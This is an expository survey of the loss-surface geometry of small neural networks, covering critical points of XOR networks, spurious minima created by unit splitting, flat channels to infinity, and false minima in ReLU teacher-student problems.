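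### Counting minima and saddles

Numerical surveys give very different counts because they study different loss surfaces. In *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem* (1996), Coetzee and Stonick searched for every critical point they could find. Their method starts from an equation with a known solution, gradually deforms it into the condition that the gradient is zero, and tracks the solution along the way. Unlike gradient descent, this finds saddles as well as minima. They used tanh units, inputs of ±1, targets of ±0.8, and a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights.

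"488 Solutions to the XOR Problem" reports 17 kinds of minimum, 44 kinds of saddle and no maxima. Swapping the hidden units, reversing the signs of all the weights of one hidden unit, or combining these changes gives up to eight equivalent versions of each kind. Counting eight versions of each gives 488 solutions, including 136 minima. This total is an upper estimate for these kinds, because some have fewer versions, such as the solution with all weights zero, which has only one.

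Only four of the 17 kinds of minimum classify all four patterns correctly, and the other 13 classify two correctly. This result does not contradict the proofs for two hidden units, because those proofs concern the error without a penalty. The penalty turns the flat saddle at zero weights into a local minimum, as it does in deep linear networks. It also stops weights from drifting to infinity, so a stalled run can settle at a finite minimum.

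Saddles outnumbered minima even more heavily in a larger test problem with 45 points and five hidden units. Coetzee and Stonick found 28 kinds of minimum and 1,694 kinds of saddle, and they regarded the saddle count as a lower bound.

Mehta and colleagues surveyed XOR networks with a cross-entropy loss and a penalty on all the weights. The number of minima grew quickly with the number of hidden units and fell with a stronger penalty. Setting all the weights to zero always gave a bad minimum. With three or more hidden units and the weakest penalty, every other minimum they found fitted the data. Cross-entropy may also make a difference, since Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig (2019), in *Visualising Basins of Attraction for the Cross-Entropy and the Squared Error*, found fewer critical points with it than with squared error on a selection of classification problems.

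Bland used no penalty and reported 16 minima, all of them solutions. He first considered a network with step-function units. A single unit can compute 14 of the 16 logical functions of two inputs, so three units allow $14^3=2{,}744$ combinations. Sixteen of these compute XOR, and together they occupy 0.076% of the weight space if all weights are equally likely within a fixed range. Bland then tested hundreds of millions of weight settings with logistic units and found 16 corresponding regions of low error. He could connect any two solutions in the same region by a path of solutions, but he found no such path between different regions.

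These regions contain only two essentially different solutions, each in eight versions. In one, the inputs that produce an output of 1 form a strip between two parallel lines, containing (0,1) and (1,0). In the other, the inputs that produce an output of 0 form a strip like this, containing (0,0) and (1,1).

Bland's count of 16 is a numerical result about finite weights. His definition of a local minimum also includes minima that the error approaches only as the weights go to infinity, but a search for descending paths from finite points cannot rule these out.

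He also ran backpropagation once from a representative of each of the 2,744 combinations, with large weights that saturated the units:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| already a solution | 16 |
| reached a solution | 408 |
| did not move | 414 |
| moved, then stopped short | 1,906 |

About 85% of the runs failed, even though Bland found a descending path from every stopping point to a solution. Ordinary training fails much less often because it starts with smaller weights.

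Yang and colleagues also saw runs stall, some for millions of steps, with a total error over the four patterns close to 1 or 2, as if the network had one or two patterns completely wrong. They called these points local minima, but in these runs they trained only two weights and held the other seven at their values in a known solution. A local minimum over those two weights may not be a local minimum over all nine.

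### A fifth point creates a real trap

Adding the centre point (0.5, 0.5) to the XOR training set, with the same target as (0,0) and (1,1), gives the two-hidden-unit network a bad local minimum at finite weights. This example comes from the work of Gori and Tesi, and *Optimal Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (Bianchini and Gori, 1996) includes it in a review of the theory.

The new point, at the centre, lies inside the strip in both kinds of XOR solution. If the strip has output 0, the network already classifies the point correctly. Bland's weights for one such solution give it an output of about 0.003. If the strip has output 1, the network misclassifies the point, and another of his solutions gives it an output of 0.993. Half of the 16 solution regions therefore no longer solve the problem once the point is added.

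With targets of 0.1 and 0.9, one can write down both an exact solution and a trap:

| | Exact solution | Trap |
|---|---|---|
| first hidden unit: weights; bias | 8, −8; −4 | 8, 8; −4 |
| second hidden unit: weights; bias | −8, 8; −4 | −8, −8; 12 |
| outgoing weights | 4.65, 4.65 | 2.90, 2.90 |
| output bias | −2.36 | −5.15 |
| outputs for (0,0) and (1,1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| outputs for (0,1) and (1,0) | 0.9 | 0.633 |
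| output for the centre | 0.1 | 0.633 |
| squared error | 0 | 0.427 |

In the trap, both hidden units depend only on the sum of the two inputs, which is 1 for (0,1), (1,0) and the centre. So the network has to give all three points the same output, and the best value is the average of their targets, 0.633.

To improve on this, the network must treat its two inputs differently. Suppose the first hidden unit's incoming weights change from 8 and 8 to $8+\delta$ and $8-\delta$. Its weighted sum rises by $\delta$ for (1,0), falls by $\delta$ for (0,1) and stays the same for the centre. All three sums are on the upper part of the sigmoid, where the curve bends downwards, so the unit loses more output on (0,1) than it gains on (1,0). The average output for these two patterns was already too low, and this change lowers it further. The same happens with the second unit. For small changes, the total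 error rises by at least $0.006\,\delta^2$.

All other small changes treat the inputs alike and cannot improve on an output of 0.633 for the three middle points, so the trap is a true local minimum. It belongs to a continuous family of weights with the same outputs, but unlike the saturated shelf, it has no nearby edge where the error starts to fall.

Symmetry can also lead gradient descent to this local minimum from further away. Swapping the two inputs leaves the set of five examples unchanged, so if each hidden unit starts with equal weights from the two inputs, gradient descent keeps them equal, and the error cannot fall below 0.427. Random starting weights break this symmetry, but runs that come close enough to the minimum still end there because the error curves upwards around it.

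vdkann's *Local minima in Multilayered Neural Networks*, a software demonstration based on the review, shows training on the five points getting stuck or not depending on the initial weights. It also links the minima to the symmetry of the examples. The demonstration does not measure how often runs fail, but it suggests using more than two hidden units to make training easier.

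## Adding a hidden unit: how a smaller network's optimum becomes a trap or a plateau

Adding a hidden unit can create new descent paths, as Rumelhart and colleagues hoped, but the smaller network's critical points also carry over to the larger one. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, showed that the best weights of a network with $H-1$ hidden units reappear in the network with $H$ units as a line of critical points, part of which can consist of false minima.

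Writing just after the XOR dispute had ended without a local minimum at finite weights, they called their result the first formal proof that local minima exist. That overlooks the single-neuron examples and the five-point trap, but those needed specially chosen data, whereas this construction works for any target and any differentiable loss.

### Splitting one unit in two

Take a network with one linear output,

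$$f(x)=v_0+\sum_j v_j\,\varphi(w_j\cdot x),$$

where $\varphi$ is tanh and $x$ includes a constant 1 for the bias. Let $\delta_c$ be the derivative of the loss on example $c$ with respect to the output. For squared error, this is the output minus the target. The gradient is then

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial v_j}=\sum_c\delta_c\,\varphi(w_j\cdot x_c),\qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial w_j}=v_j\sum_c\delta_c\,\varphi'(w_j\cdot x_c)\,x_c .$$

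Suppose the smaller network is at a critical point, and one of its units has incoming weights $u$ and outgoing weight $v$. We can replace this unit with two copies that both have incoming weights $u$ but have outgoing weights $\lambda v$ and $(1-\lambda)v$. Together they contribute $v\varphi(u\cdot x)$, as the original did, so the output and every $\delta_c$ stay the same.

The derivative for each copy's outgoing weight is the same sum as in the smaller network, where it was zero. The derivatives for the two copies' incoming weights are $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ times the original ones, so they are zero too. Every real $\lambda$ therefore gives a critical point of the larger network, even outside the range from 0 to 1. With $\lambda=2$, for example, the outgoing weights are $2v$ and $-v$.

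Another way to add a unit without changing the output is to give it an outgoing weight of zero. If its incoming weights are also zero except for the bias, the result is again a critical point, but Fukumizu and Amari proved that it is always a saddle, for much the same reason as with idle units in linear networks.

### Which part of the line is a trap

The two copies can do something new only if their incoming weights differ. Move them apart to $u+(1-\lambda)\eta$ and $u-\lambda\eta$, so that their average, weighted by the outgoing weights, stays at $u$. The first-order changes in the output cancel, and the error changes by approximately

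$$\tfrac12\,\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\eta^\top A_2\,\eta,\qquad A_2=v\sum_c\delta_c\,\varphi''(u\cdot x_c)\,x_cx_c^\top .$$

The matrix $A_2$ measures whether separating the copies would reduce the smaller network's remaining errors. Separation changes the output on each example in proportion to $\varphi''$, the curvature of the unit's response, and $\delta_c$ determines whether that change lowers or raises the loss. The factor $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is positive when the two outgoing weights have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs, so a separation that raises the loss in one case lowers it in the other.

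Fukumizu and Amari's Theorem 3 follows from this calculation. It assumes that the smaller network is at a local minimum where the error curves upwards in every direction.

| $A_2$ | $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 | $\lambda$ below 0 or above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| positive definite | local minima | saddles |
| negative definite | saddles | local minima |
| both positive and negative eigenvalues | saddles | saddles |

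The points $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$ are saddles in all three cases. When $A_2$ is definite, the local minima are always spurious, because the saddles on the same line have the same error as the minima and have points with lower error nearby.

A network with one input, no biases and three examples is enough to show this. The inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and the targets are 4.862, 8.2 and 9.188. A single tanh unit has a local minimum at an incoming weight of 0.549 and an outgoing weight of 10. Its outputs there are 5, 8 and 9.286, and half the sum of the squared errors is 0.034. Here $A_2$ is a single number, about 1.32.

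Separating the two units' incoming weights by a small $\eta$ raises the error by about $0.16\,\eta^2$ if we split the outgoing weight into 5 and 5, but lowers it by about $1.3\,\eta^2$ if we split it into 20 and $-10$. Two units can fit all three targets almost exactly, with incoming weights of 0.75 and 1.487 and outgoing weights of 13.85 and $-4.36$. One outgoing weight has to change sign to reach this fit from the even split.

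### Why the trap behaves like a plateau

Gradient flow that converges to the segment of local minima stays there. Units that start out identical stay identical. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) proved in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that two different units never become identical in finite time, so gradient flow starting from different units can only approach the segment gradually.

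Online learning keeps moving the weights even on the segment, because the gradients of the individual examples sum to zero there without each being zero. The error is constant along the line, so nothing pushes $\lambda$ back. According to Fukumizu and Amari, the weights wander along the segment until $\lambda$ leaves the range of local minima, and then the error falls. They expect this to take a long time because the motion is a random walk.

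Based on the gradient formulas, the delay may have two further causes. First, while the incoming weights are exactly equal, each example changes both outgoing weights by the same amount, so the difference between the outgoing weights stays constant. That difference changes only once noise has separated the incoming weights, and near the segment gradient descent keeps pulling those back together. Second, the escape is slow at first. In the three-example network, the downward curvature along $\eta$ is only about 0.013 at $\lambda=1.01$, compared with 2.6 at $\lambda=2$.

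Fukumizu and Amari tested both claims numerically. For the local minima, they used a network with one input, two logistic hidden units and no biases. They drew 100 inputs from a normal distribution with variance 4 and computed the targets as $2\varphi(x)-\varphi(4x)$ plus noise with variance 0.0001. After 20,000 steps of gradient descent, a network with one hidden unit had an incoming weight of 0.475 and an outgoing weight of 0.984, and $A_2$ was 1.910. They split the unit evenly and evaluated the error at a million random points nearby, with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each weight. All of these points had a higher error than the split network.

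To study the plateau, they used a network with two inputs, three tanh hidden units and no biases, and 100 normally distributed inputs with variance 25 in each coordinate. The target was also a three-unit network, so a perfect fit existed. $A_2$ often had eigenvalues of both signs, but for some data sets and starting weights it was definite. They started online learning near one of the resulting local minima. The error stayed almost level for about 50,000 passes through the data, then dropped steeply as the two copies' incoming weights moved away from their shared value.

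This run supports the explanation of the plateau, but it does not measure how often training reaches a plateau, since the weights started on one. The examples also came in a fixed cycle, so the "random" fluctuation was not strictly random.

*Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) predicts that, when the data contain a little noise, gradient descent first passes such plateaus, at saddles inherited from smaller networks, then passes through the region of the true solution, and finally settles at weights that fit the noise.

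### Several outputs and ReLU units

The traps become much less likely when the network has more than one output. Each copy then has a vector of outgoing weights, and the two vectors can change by opposite amounts $\xi$ and $-\xi$ while the incoming weights separate. This adds a term proportional to $\xi^\top F\eta$ to the error, where

$$F=\sum_c \delta_c\,\varphi'(u\cdot x_c)\,x_c^\top$$

and $\delta_c$ is now a vector with one entry per output. With a single output, $F$ has to be zero at a critical point where $v\ne0$. With several outputs, only its product with the outgoing weights, $v^\top F$, has to be zero. If $F$ itself is not zero, some choice of $\xi$ and $\eta$ makes the new term negative, and making $\xi$ large relative to $\eta$ lets it outweigh the term from $A_2$.

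Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization*, proved that the copies then form a saddle for every split in which each copy has nonzero outgoing weight, if the matrix corresponding to $A_2$ is definite and $F\ne0$. The copies also form a saddle if that matrix has eigenvalues of both signs.

If a new ReLU unit is off for every training example, small changes to its weights have no effect, so adding it always turns a local minimum of the smaller network into a local minimum of the larger one. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* shows that splitting a unit that is locally constant likewise produces only local minima, while splitting one that is "locally effective" always produces a saddle somewhere on the plateau. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026)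 found in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* that active ReLU units can also end up as copies of each other.

### Counting the copies

Each of these lines occurs many times on the error surface. As in the XOR surveys, swapping hidden units or reversing all the signs of one tanh unit leaves the output unchanged. With $H$ hidden units there are $H!$ orders and $2^H$ choices of sign, so a typical set of weights has

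$$2^H\,H!$$

equivalent versions, or about 3.7 billion for ten hidden units. Weights with two identical units have fewer versions, because swapping those two changes nothing.

These copies do not make training harder in themselves, since good and bad weights both have them. Training difficulty depends on how the numbers of good and bad copies compare as the network grows. Şimşek and colleagues studied this for units that can be swapped but have no sign symmetry. They assumed that a task needs at least $r^*$ hidden units and that a network of that size has only one solution, apart from the order of its units.

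That network has $r^*!$ isolated global minima. Adding one unit is enough to connect them all. When the new unit is spare, meaning its outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can move freely until they match those of another unit. The outgoing weight can then shift from the old unit to the new one, which leaves the old unit spare. Repeating these steps can put the units in any order without changing the error.

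A critical point of a smaller network with $r$ units also expands into families of critical points when the network has $m$ units. The number of families is the number of ways to make each of the $m$ units a copy of one of the $r$ originals, with every original used at least once:

$$G(r,m)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}(-1)^{r-i}\binom{r}{i}\,i^m .$$

A similar but longer formula, $T(r^*,m)$, counts the families of global minima. It is larger than $G(r^*,m)$ because spare units can also have outgoing weights that add up to zero. For example, $T(2,3)=12$ and $T(3,4)=60$.

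Suppose a task needs 30 units and the network has 31. By the formulas, each critical point of the 29-unit network produces about 6.6 families of non-global critical points for each family of global minima, and each critical point of the 28-unit network adds about 30 more. In a very wide network, families of global minima outnumber the non-global families. If the smaller networks don't have too many distinct critical points, the ratio of non-global to global families is at most $((r^*-1)/r^*)^m$, which approaches zero as $m$ grows.

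Şimşek and colleagues trained networks of width 5 and width 45 on targets from a four-unit network, using 50 random starts for each width. The wider networks consistently reached a global minimum, but only some of the narrower ones did. Şimşek and colleagues relate the failures to the large number of saddles.

The counts explain the wide network better than the narrow one. At width 5, each critical point of the three-unit network gives 150 families of critical points, against 360 families of global minima, so the saddles outnumber the minima only if the three-unit network has several distinct critical points. At width 45, the ratio is below 0.000003. The counts also don't measure basins of attraction. Şimşek and colleagues proved that a strict saddle of a smaller network produces only strict saddles in a larger one, which delay descent but do not normally stop it. A local minimum of the smaller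 network may produce saddles or local minima.

### How often training ends with duplicated units

In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) measured how often training from ordinary random starts ends at local minima with duplicated units. They trained networks with two inputs, one output and one to five hidden units on a bumpy target function, using 10,000 examples and a numerical solver that follows gradient flow closely. The number of runs doubled with each added unit, from 100 to 1,600. Without biases, between 10% and 30% of runs ended on a segment of these minima. Networks of different widths often reached exactly the same error because they computed the same function.

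When they gave the units biases, almost all of these endings disappeared. A bias adds a row and a column to $A_2$, and the line contains a trap only if all the eigenvalues of the larger matrix have the same sign. Fukumizu and Amari's simulations had no biases, so they are a poor guide to how often traps occur in ordinary networks. For networks with several outputs or several hidden layers, Martinelli and colleagues cite the argument in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* that the conditions for a trap are extremely unlikely to hold in practice.

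### Flat channels to infinity

Martinelli and colleagues found a different structure, which they call a channel to infinity, that remains common in networks with biases. Along the channel, the incoming weights of two units become more and more alike, while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The error keeps falling, but extremely slowly. Far out, the channel runs parallel to a line of duplicated units, toward very large positive or negative $\lambda$.

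The two units do not cancel out, because a small difference between them multiplied by a large weight can be substantial. Write their incoming weights as $w+\epsilon\Delta$ and $w-\epsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta$ has length 1, and let their outgoing weights $a_1$ and $a_2$ satisfy $a_1+a_2=c$ and $\epsilon(a_1-a_2)=a$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero with $c$ and $a$ fixed, the pair computes

$$c\,\varphi(w\cdot x)+a\,(\Delta\cdot x)\,\varphi'(w\cdot x).$$

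The second term, called a gated linear unit, multiplies a linear function of the input by a "gate" that depends on $w\cdot x$. If the units are softplus, $\varphi(s)=\ln(1+e^s)$, the gate is the logistic function.

For example, two tanh units with incoming weights of 1.01 and 0.99 and outgoing weights of 50 and $-50$ contribute about 38.3 and $-37.9$ at an input of 1. Their sum is 0.42, which matches $x\,\varphi'(x)$. At an input of 3, the sum is about 0.03. A single tanh unit cannot produce an output that rises and then falls.

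To find out how often training enters a channel, Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 networks with biases from standard random starts. The networks had one to three hidden layers and up to 16 inputs. They counted a run as entering a channel if the weights had become very large, two units had nearly parallel incoming weights, and more than 90% of the movement was along the channel. They report that training had a substantial probability of reaching a channel on every data set, and a higher probability when the target function was rougher. In deeper networks, channels appeared in every hidden layer, sometimes in several at once, and some channels involved three or more units.

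The errors in the channels were similar to those at finite local minima, so training that enters a channel has not necessarily failed. In one small example, the global optimum is at infinity in one of two channels. The network has one input and two hidden units without biases, which use the error function, another sigmoid. The target rises in two steps. A single such unit fits it badly, but a unit combined with its own derivative fits it well. The surface also has a segment of duplicated-unit minima.

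Showing that channels in larger networks also end in minima at infinity is harder. The solver never stopped inside a channel, but it never got very far along one either. Martinelli and colleagues therefore alternated between halving $\epsilon$ and letting the other weights adjust. In the network they tested this way, the error kept falling and $w$, $\Delta$, $c$ and $a$ appeared to settle. This is good numerical evidence for that network but not a general proof.

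*SAD Neural Networks* (Kranz, Gallon and colleagues, 2025) proved that for common smooth output functions, gradient flow either converges to a critical point or diverges to infinity while the error approaches a limit. A channel that never ends is an example of the second outcome.

Ordinary training stops early in a channel for two reasons. First, the slope along the channel shrinks like $\epsilon^3$, where $\epsilon$ is the distance between the two units, so it falls by a factor of eight each time the difference between their outgoing weights doubles. Second, the curvature across the channel grows like $1/\epsilon^2$, and gradient descent with step size $s$ is stable only while the curvature stays below $2/s$. A step size 100 times smaller therefore lets the two units get only ten times closer together.

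In the two-unit example, both stochastic gradient descent and Adam, a common method that adapts the step size for each weight, entered the channels easily and then got stuck. A small penalty on the weights would also stop the run at a finite point. Either run appears to have reached a flat local minimum with moderate weights. Comparing the hidden units can reveal that the run is in a channel, because a pair in a channel has nearly equal incoming weights and large outgoing weights of opposite sign.

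## Small ReLU networks: false minima that descent reaches

The error surface of XOR has no false minimum at finite weights for a network with two sigmoid hidden units, but it has infinitely many for a network with two ReLU units. A ReLU unit is exactly linear as long as its weighted sum stays positive. If every hidden unit is on for every training example, the whole network computes a linear function plus a constant, and still does after any small change to the weights. Weights that give the best linear fit are therefore a local minimum, even if the same network could fit the data much better by switching some units off for some examples.

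### XOR with two ReLU units

For XOR with targets of 0 and 1, the best linear fit is the constant ½, and its squared error over the four patterns is 1. One trap gives both hidden units incoming weights of 1 and 1, a bias of 1 and an outgoing weight of zero, with an output bias of ½. The hidden sums are 1, 2, 2 and 3, so no small change switches a unit off. Yet two ReLU units can solve XOR exactly:

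$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1).$$

The first unit counts how many inputs are 1, and the second cancels that count when both are.

This trap is a flat region with an edge, like the saturated region in the sigmoid network. Lowering one unit's bias from 1 towards $-1$ doesn't change the error, because the unit's outgoing weight is zero. Once the bias is negative, the unit is off for $(0,0)$, and making its outgoing weight slightly negative lowers the error. Gradient flow that starts close enough to the flat region still ends in it, though updating after each example may eventually push the weights out, as with duplicated units.

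In a second trap, both units are off for every pattern. The output then equals the output bias, which settles at ½, and the error is again 1. The hidden units receive no gradient, even from single examples.

Random starts land in these regions fairly often. If a unit's two weights and its bias are independent Gaussians with the same variance, the unit is on for all four patterns with probability 0.277, and off for all four with the same probability. Both units are therefore off for all four patterns in about 8% of starts, and those runs always fail. In about 31% of starts, including that 8%, each unit is either on for all patterns or off for all of them, so the network begins as a linear function. If at least one unit is on, training may move the network out of that region.

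If the inputs are coded as $\pm1$ instead of 0 and 1, and the biases start at zero, a unit's weighted sums for $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ have opposite signs, so no unit can start out active for all four patterns or inactive for all four.

### The same trap on almost every data set

In 2016, Świrszcz and colleagues constructed particular data sets on which ReLU networks have bad minima. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* proves that almost any data set will do. The theorem covers squared error and one hidden layer, under four conditions:

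- The network has one output, and no linear function plus a constant fits the targets exactly.
- All the inputs are distinct.
- The output function is linear on each side of zero, with a positive slope on the right and a different, non-negative slope on the left. ReLU and leaky ReLU both qualify.
- The hidden layer has at least two units.

There are then infinitely many spurious local minima with the same error as the best linear fit. XOR meets all four conditions.

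The construction uses one hidden unit to do the linear regression. If $\bar y_i$ is the least-squares prediction for example $i$ and $\eta$ is a number below every $\bar y_i$, this unit computes $\bar y_i-\eta$, which is always positive, and the output bias adds $\eta$ back. The other units are active on every example, but their outgoing weights are zero. A small change to the weights changes the output by a linear function of the input. Least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with every such function, so the squared error rises by exactly the squared size of the change, or stays the same if the output does.

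It takes more work to show that the network can do better than a straight line. Christof and Kowalczyk (2022), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima*, derive this from the universal approximation theorem, according to which sums of enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. For one hidden layer, a version of the argument is short. Let $r_i$ be the residuals of the linear fit, which are not all zero. Suppose that

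$$\sum_i r_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a\cdot x_i+c)=0$$

for every choice of $a$ and $c$. The same would then hold for every sum of units, and so for every function on the examples, including the residuals themselves. That would make $\sum_i r_i^2$ zero, a contradiction. So some unit has a nonzero sum. Give a spare unit those incoming weights, and a small outgoing weight of the right sign lowers the error. This also means that the trap is always a shelf in these networks, because changing the incoming weights of a spare unit costs nothing.

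Christof and Kowalczyk's theorem applies to networks of any depth with at least two units in each hidden layer. The activation functions must be continuous, must not be polynomials, and must be exactly linear, but not constant, on some interval. The derivative of the loss must vanish only at a perfect fit, and a best linear fit must exist. The false minima then form a set of dimension at least $m-d-1$, where $m$ is the number of weights and $d$ the number of inputs. The bound is $d+1$ less than $m$ because the $d$ slopes and the constant of the linear fit must take their best values. For the XOR network, this gives at least six of nine dimensions.

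Their second theorem covers layers whose output can become constant, as a ReLU layer's does when all its units are off. It holds for any width. These traps have dimension at least $m-1$, since only the output bias has to take a particular value.

Neither theorem covers sigmoids such as tanh, because no part of their curve is exactly straight or flat. A tanh network can approximate a linear function arbitrarily closely, but the slight curvature that remains may be enough to let descent keep lowering the loss where a ReLU network would get stuck. This is why the XOR result for sigmoid units does not carry over to ReLU.

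A network stuck at a false minimum can still classify every pattern correctly. One example is AND with targets of 0 and 1, which also meets the conditions. The best linear fit is $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac14$, with outputs of $-0.25$, $0.25$, $0.25$ and $0.75$. Its total squared error is 0.25, whereas the single unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ fits the targets exactly. With a cut-off at ½, the linear fit nevertheless classifies all four patterns correctly. On XOR, the best linear fit outputs ½ for every pattern, so it cannot separate the classes. For squared error on finite data, Christof and Kowalczyk report from earlier work that false minima can be arbitrarily bad, and that a penalty on the weights does not remove them in general.

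I think these theorems are decisive about the loss surface but only weak evidence about how often training ends in the linear-fit trap. On a large data set, a unit can be on for every example only if its bias outweighs the most unfavourable input, and common initialisations set the biases to zero.

### Dead units and the exact global minimum

Arnulf Jentzen and co-authors have proved that gradient descent can have a positive probability of missing the global minimum, and in some settings a high probability. Dead units, which are off for every training example, can make this probability high.

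Suppose the inputs fill the unit square and the target is the product $x_1x_2$, which no finite number of ReLU units can fit exactly. A unit that outputs zero at all four corners outputs zero on the whole square, and this happens with probability 0.277 when its weights and bias are Gaussian. Such a unit is called dead. It gets no gradient, so it stays dead throughout training. By the argument about residuals, a network with a dead unit cannot be at a global minimum, because some other choice of incoming weights for that unit, with a small outgoing weight, would lower the error. With ten hidden units, about 96% of starts have at least one dead unit, and all those runs miss the global minimum. The percentage approaches 100 as the network gets wider.

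This failure is much milder than the one on XOR. A network with three dead units out of ten can still do as well as the best network with seven, which may be good enough. All ten units are dead in fewer than three starts in a million. Wider networks are more likely to miss the exact minimum, but they also have more live units.

### Learning from a teacher network

Neither the linear-fit trap nor the dead-unit trap can occur if the inputs are symmetric about zero and the units have no biases, since every unit with nonzero weights is then on for half of the inputs. Gradient descent still often gets stuck in such networks.

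The standard test is a teacher–student problem. A fixed "teacher" network generates the targets, and a "student" network of the same kind learns to reproduce them, so zero error is possible by design. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, used a teacher with $k$ units, a student with $n$ units, and outgoing weights fixed at 1. The error is

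$$F(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x)-\sum_{j=1}^k \mathrm{ReLU}(v_j\cdot x)\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $x$ has a standard Gaussian distribution and the teacher's weight vectors $v_j$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The average is over all possible inputs, so false minima cannot be an accident of a small sample.

The error and its derivatives have exact formulas, but nobody knew how to solve for the critical points. Safran and Shamir therefore ran gradient descent until it stalled, then proved by computer that a local minimum lay nearby. Suppose that at the stalled point $w$ the gradient has length at most $\varepsilon$, the smallest curvature is $\lambda>0$, and the third derivatives nearby are at most $B$. At distance $t$ in any direction $u$,

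$$F(w+tu)\;\ge\;F(w)-\varepsilon t+\tfrac12\lambda t^2-\tfrac16Bt^3 .$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the right-hand side exceeds $F(w)$ in every direction at some small radius. The lowest point in the ball of that radius is then in the ball's interior, so it is a local minimum. If $F(w)$ is also well above zero, the minimum is spurious. The program used arithmetic with guaranteed precision, so rounding could not invalidate the proof. The minima were within two millionths of the stalled points.

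This proved that false minima exist for every $n=k$ from 6 to 20, and for several cases with one extra student unit. They also exist for nearly all randomly chosen teachers of these sizes if the input dimension is high enough, because random vectors in high dimensions are almost perpendicular.

Safran and Shamir also counted how many of 1,000 random starts ended in a verified false minimum:

| Teacher units | Same number of student units | One extra | Two extra |
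|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | 0 |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0 |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% | 0 |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0 |

With fewer than six units on each side, descent always seemed to find the global minimum.

These false minima are common, but their error is low. When the student and teacher have six units each, the false minimum has an error of 0.025, compared with 0.27 for the best linear function plus a constant. With 20 units, the false minima have an average error of 0.033, compared with 0.91. A student stuck in one of these minima has learned most of the nonlinear part of the teacher's function.

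### How one reversed unit survives

In the six-unit trap, five of the student's units each nearly match a different teacher unit, with a component of 0.987 along that unit's vector. The sixth points away from the remaining teacher vector, with a component of $-0.60$ along it. One would expect gradient descent to turn the sixth unit toward that vector.

It does not, because the other five have made up for most of the damage. The identity

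$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\tfrac12|z|+\tfrac12z$$

shows how. A unit pointing the wrong way has the right $|z|$ part, apart from its size, since $|-z|=|z|$. Only its linear part has the wrong sign. But the linear parts of all the units add up to $\tfrac12(\sum_iw_i)\cdot x$, which depends only on the sum of the weight vectors, so other units can correct it. In the six-unit trap, each of the five good units leans towards the neglected teacher vector, with a component of 0.308 along it. The total along that vector is $5\times0.308-0.60=0.94$, close to the teacher's 1. The remaining mismatch in the linear part accounts for only about 2% of the error, and the rest comes from the $|z|$ parts, which the leaning has distorted.

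In a larger network, each unit's weight vector needs to tilt less, which may be one reason false minima become more common as networks grow.

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, found that the whole loss surface is structured around these reversed units. They call a student unit "anti-aligned" if it points away from its teacher vector, and call the other units' adjustment "compensation". They track the dot products between student vectors and between student and teacher vectors, rather than every weight. With Gaussian inputs, the error depends only on these products, and the products obey a closed set of equations that is independent of the number of inputs.

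The conditions for a critical point reduce to eleven equations if the student and teacher have equal width and the student units form two groups, aligned and anti-aligned, with all units in a group behaving alike. The solutions form families, one for each number of anti-aligned units. Each family has its own error, so the errors at which training stops fall into separate bands. Huang and colleagues ran 10,000 random starts, and the final errors clustered at the predicted values. With a few hundred inputs and a random teacher, the bands widened but stayed in place.

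With more anti-aligned units, the aligned ones have more to compensate for, and eventually the arrangement becomes unstable. The mechanism also depends on the output function. Leaky ReLU networks had anti-aligned units too, but networks with the error function, a sigmoid, did not. This fits the identity above, because the error function satisfies $f(-z)=-f(z)$, so reversing a unit flips the sign of its entire output and leaves no part of it correct.

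### What one or two extra units change

Extra units help a great deal in these experiments. The theory explains part of the improvement.

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, applied Fukumizu and Amari's unit splitting to these false minima, replacing one unit $w_i$ with $\alpha w_i$ and $(1-\alpha)w_i$. For the perpendicular teacher, they proved that every false minimum with $n\le k$ has at least one unit that can be split to produce a saddle for all $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, provided the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to at most $k$. The six-unit trap meets this condition because its lengths add up to 5.98.

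They could not prove that every false minimum meets this condition, only that the sum is at most $kn$. They therefore ran gradient descent 500 times for each size from 6 to 100, plus 100 runs starting from very large weights. Every minimum they found met the condition, and whichever unit they split, the result was a saddle. The evidence for this part is strong, though it covers only minima that descent reaches.

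Extra units do not simplify the surface everywhere. With equal widths, the error is strongly convex around each global minimum, so descent that starts close enough converges quickly. Safran and colleagues proved that with a single extra unit, the error is no longer even convex there. Extra units must therefore help by removing traps elsewhere on the surface.

Some minima exist only in the wider network, and the analysis of splitting also does not cover these. Safran and Shamir verified one with eight teacher units and nine student units. Seven student units each closely match a teacher unit, and the other two point away from the eighth teacher vector in different directions. These two are not copies of one unit, so this minimum does not come from splitting.

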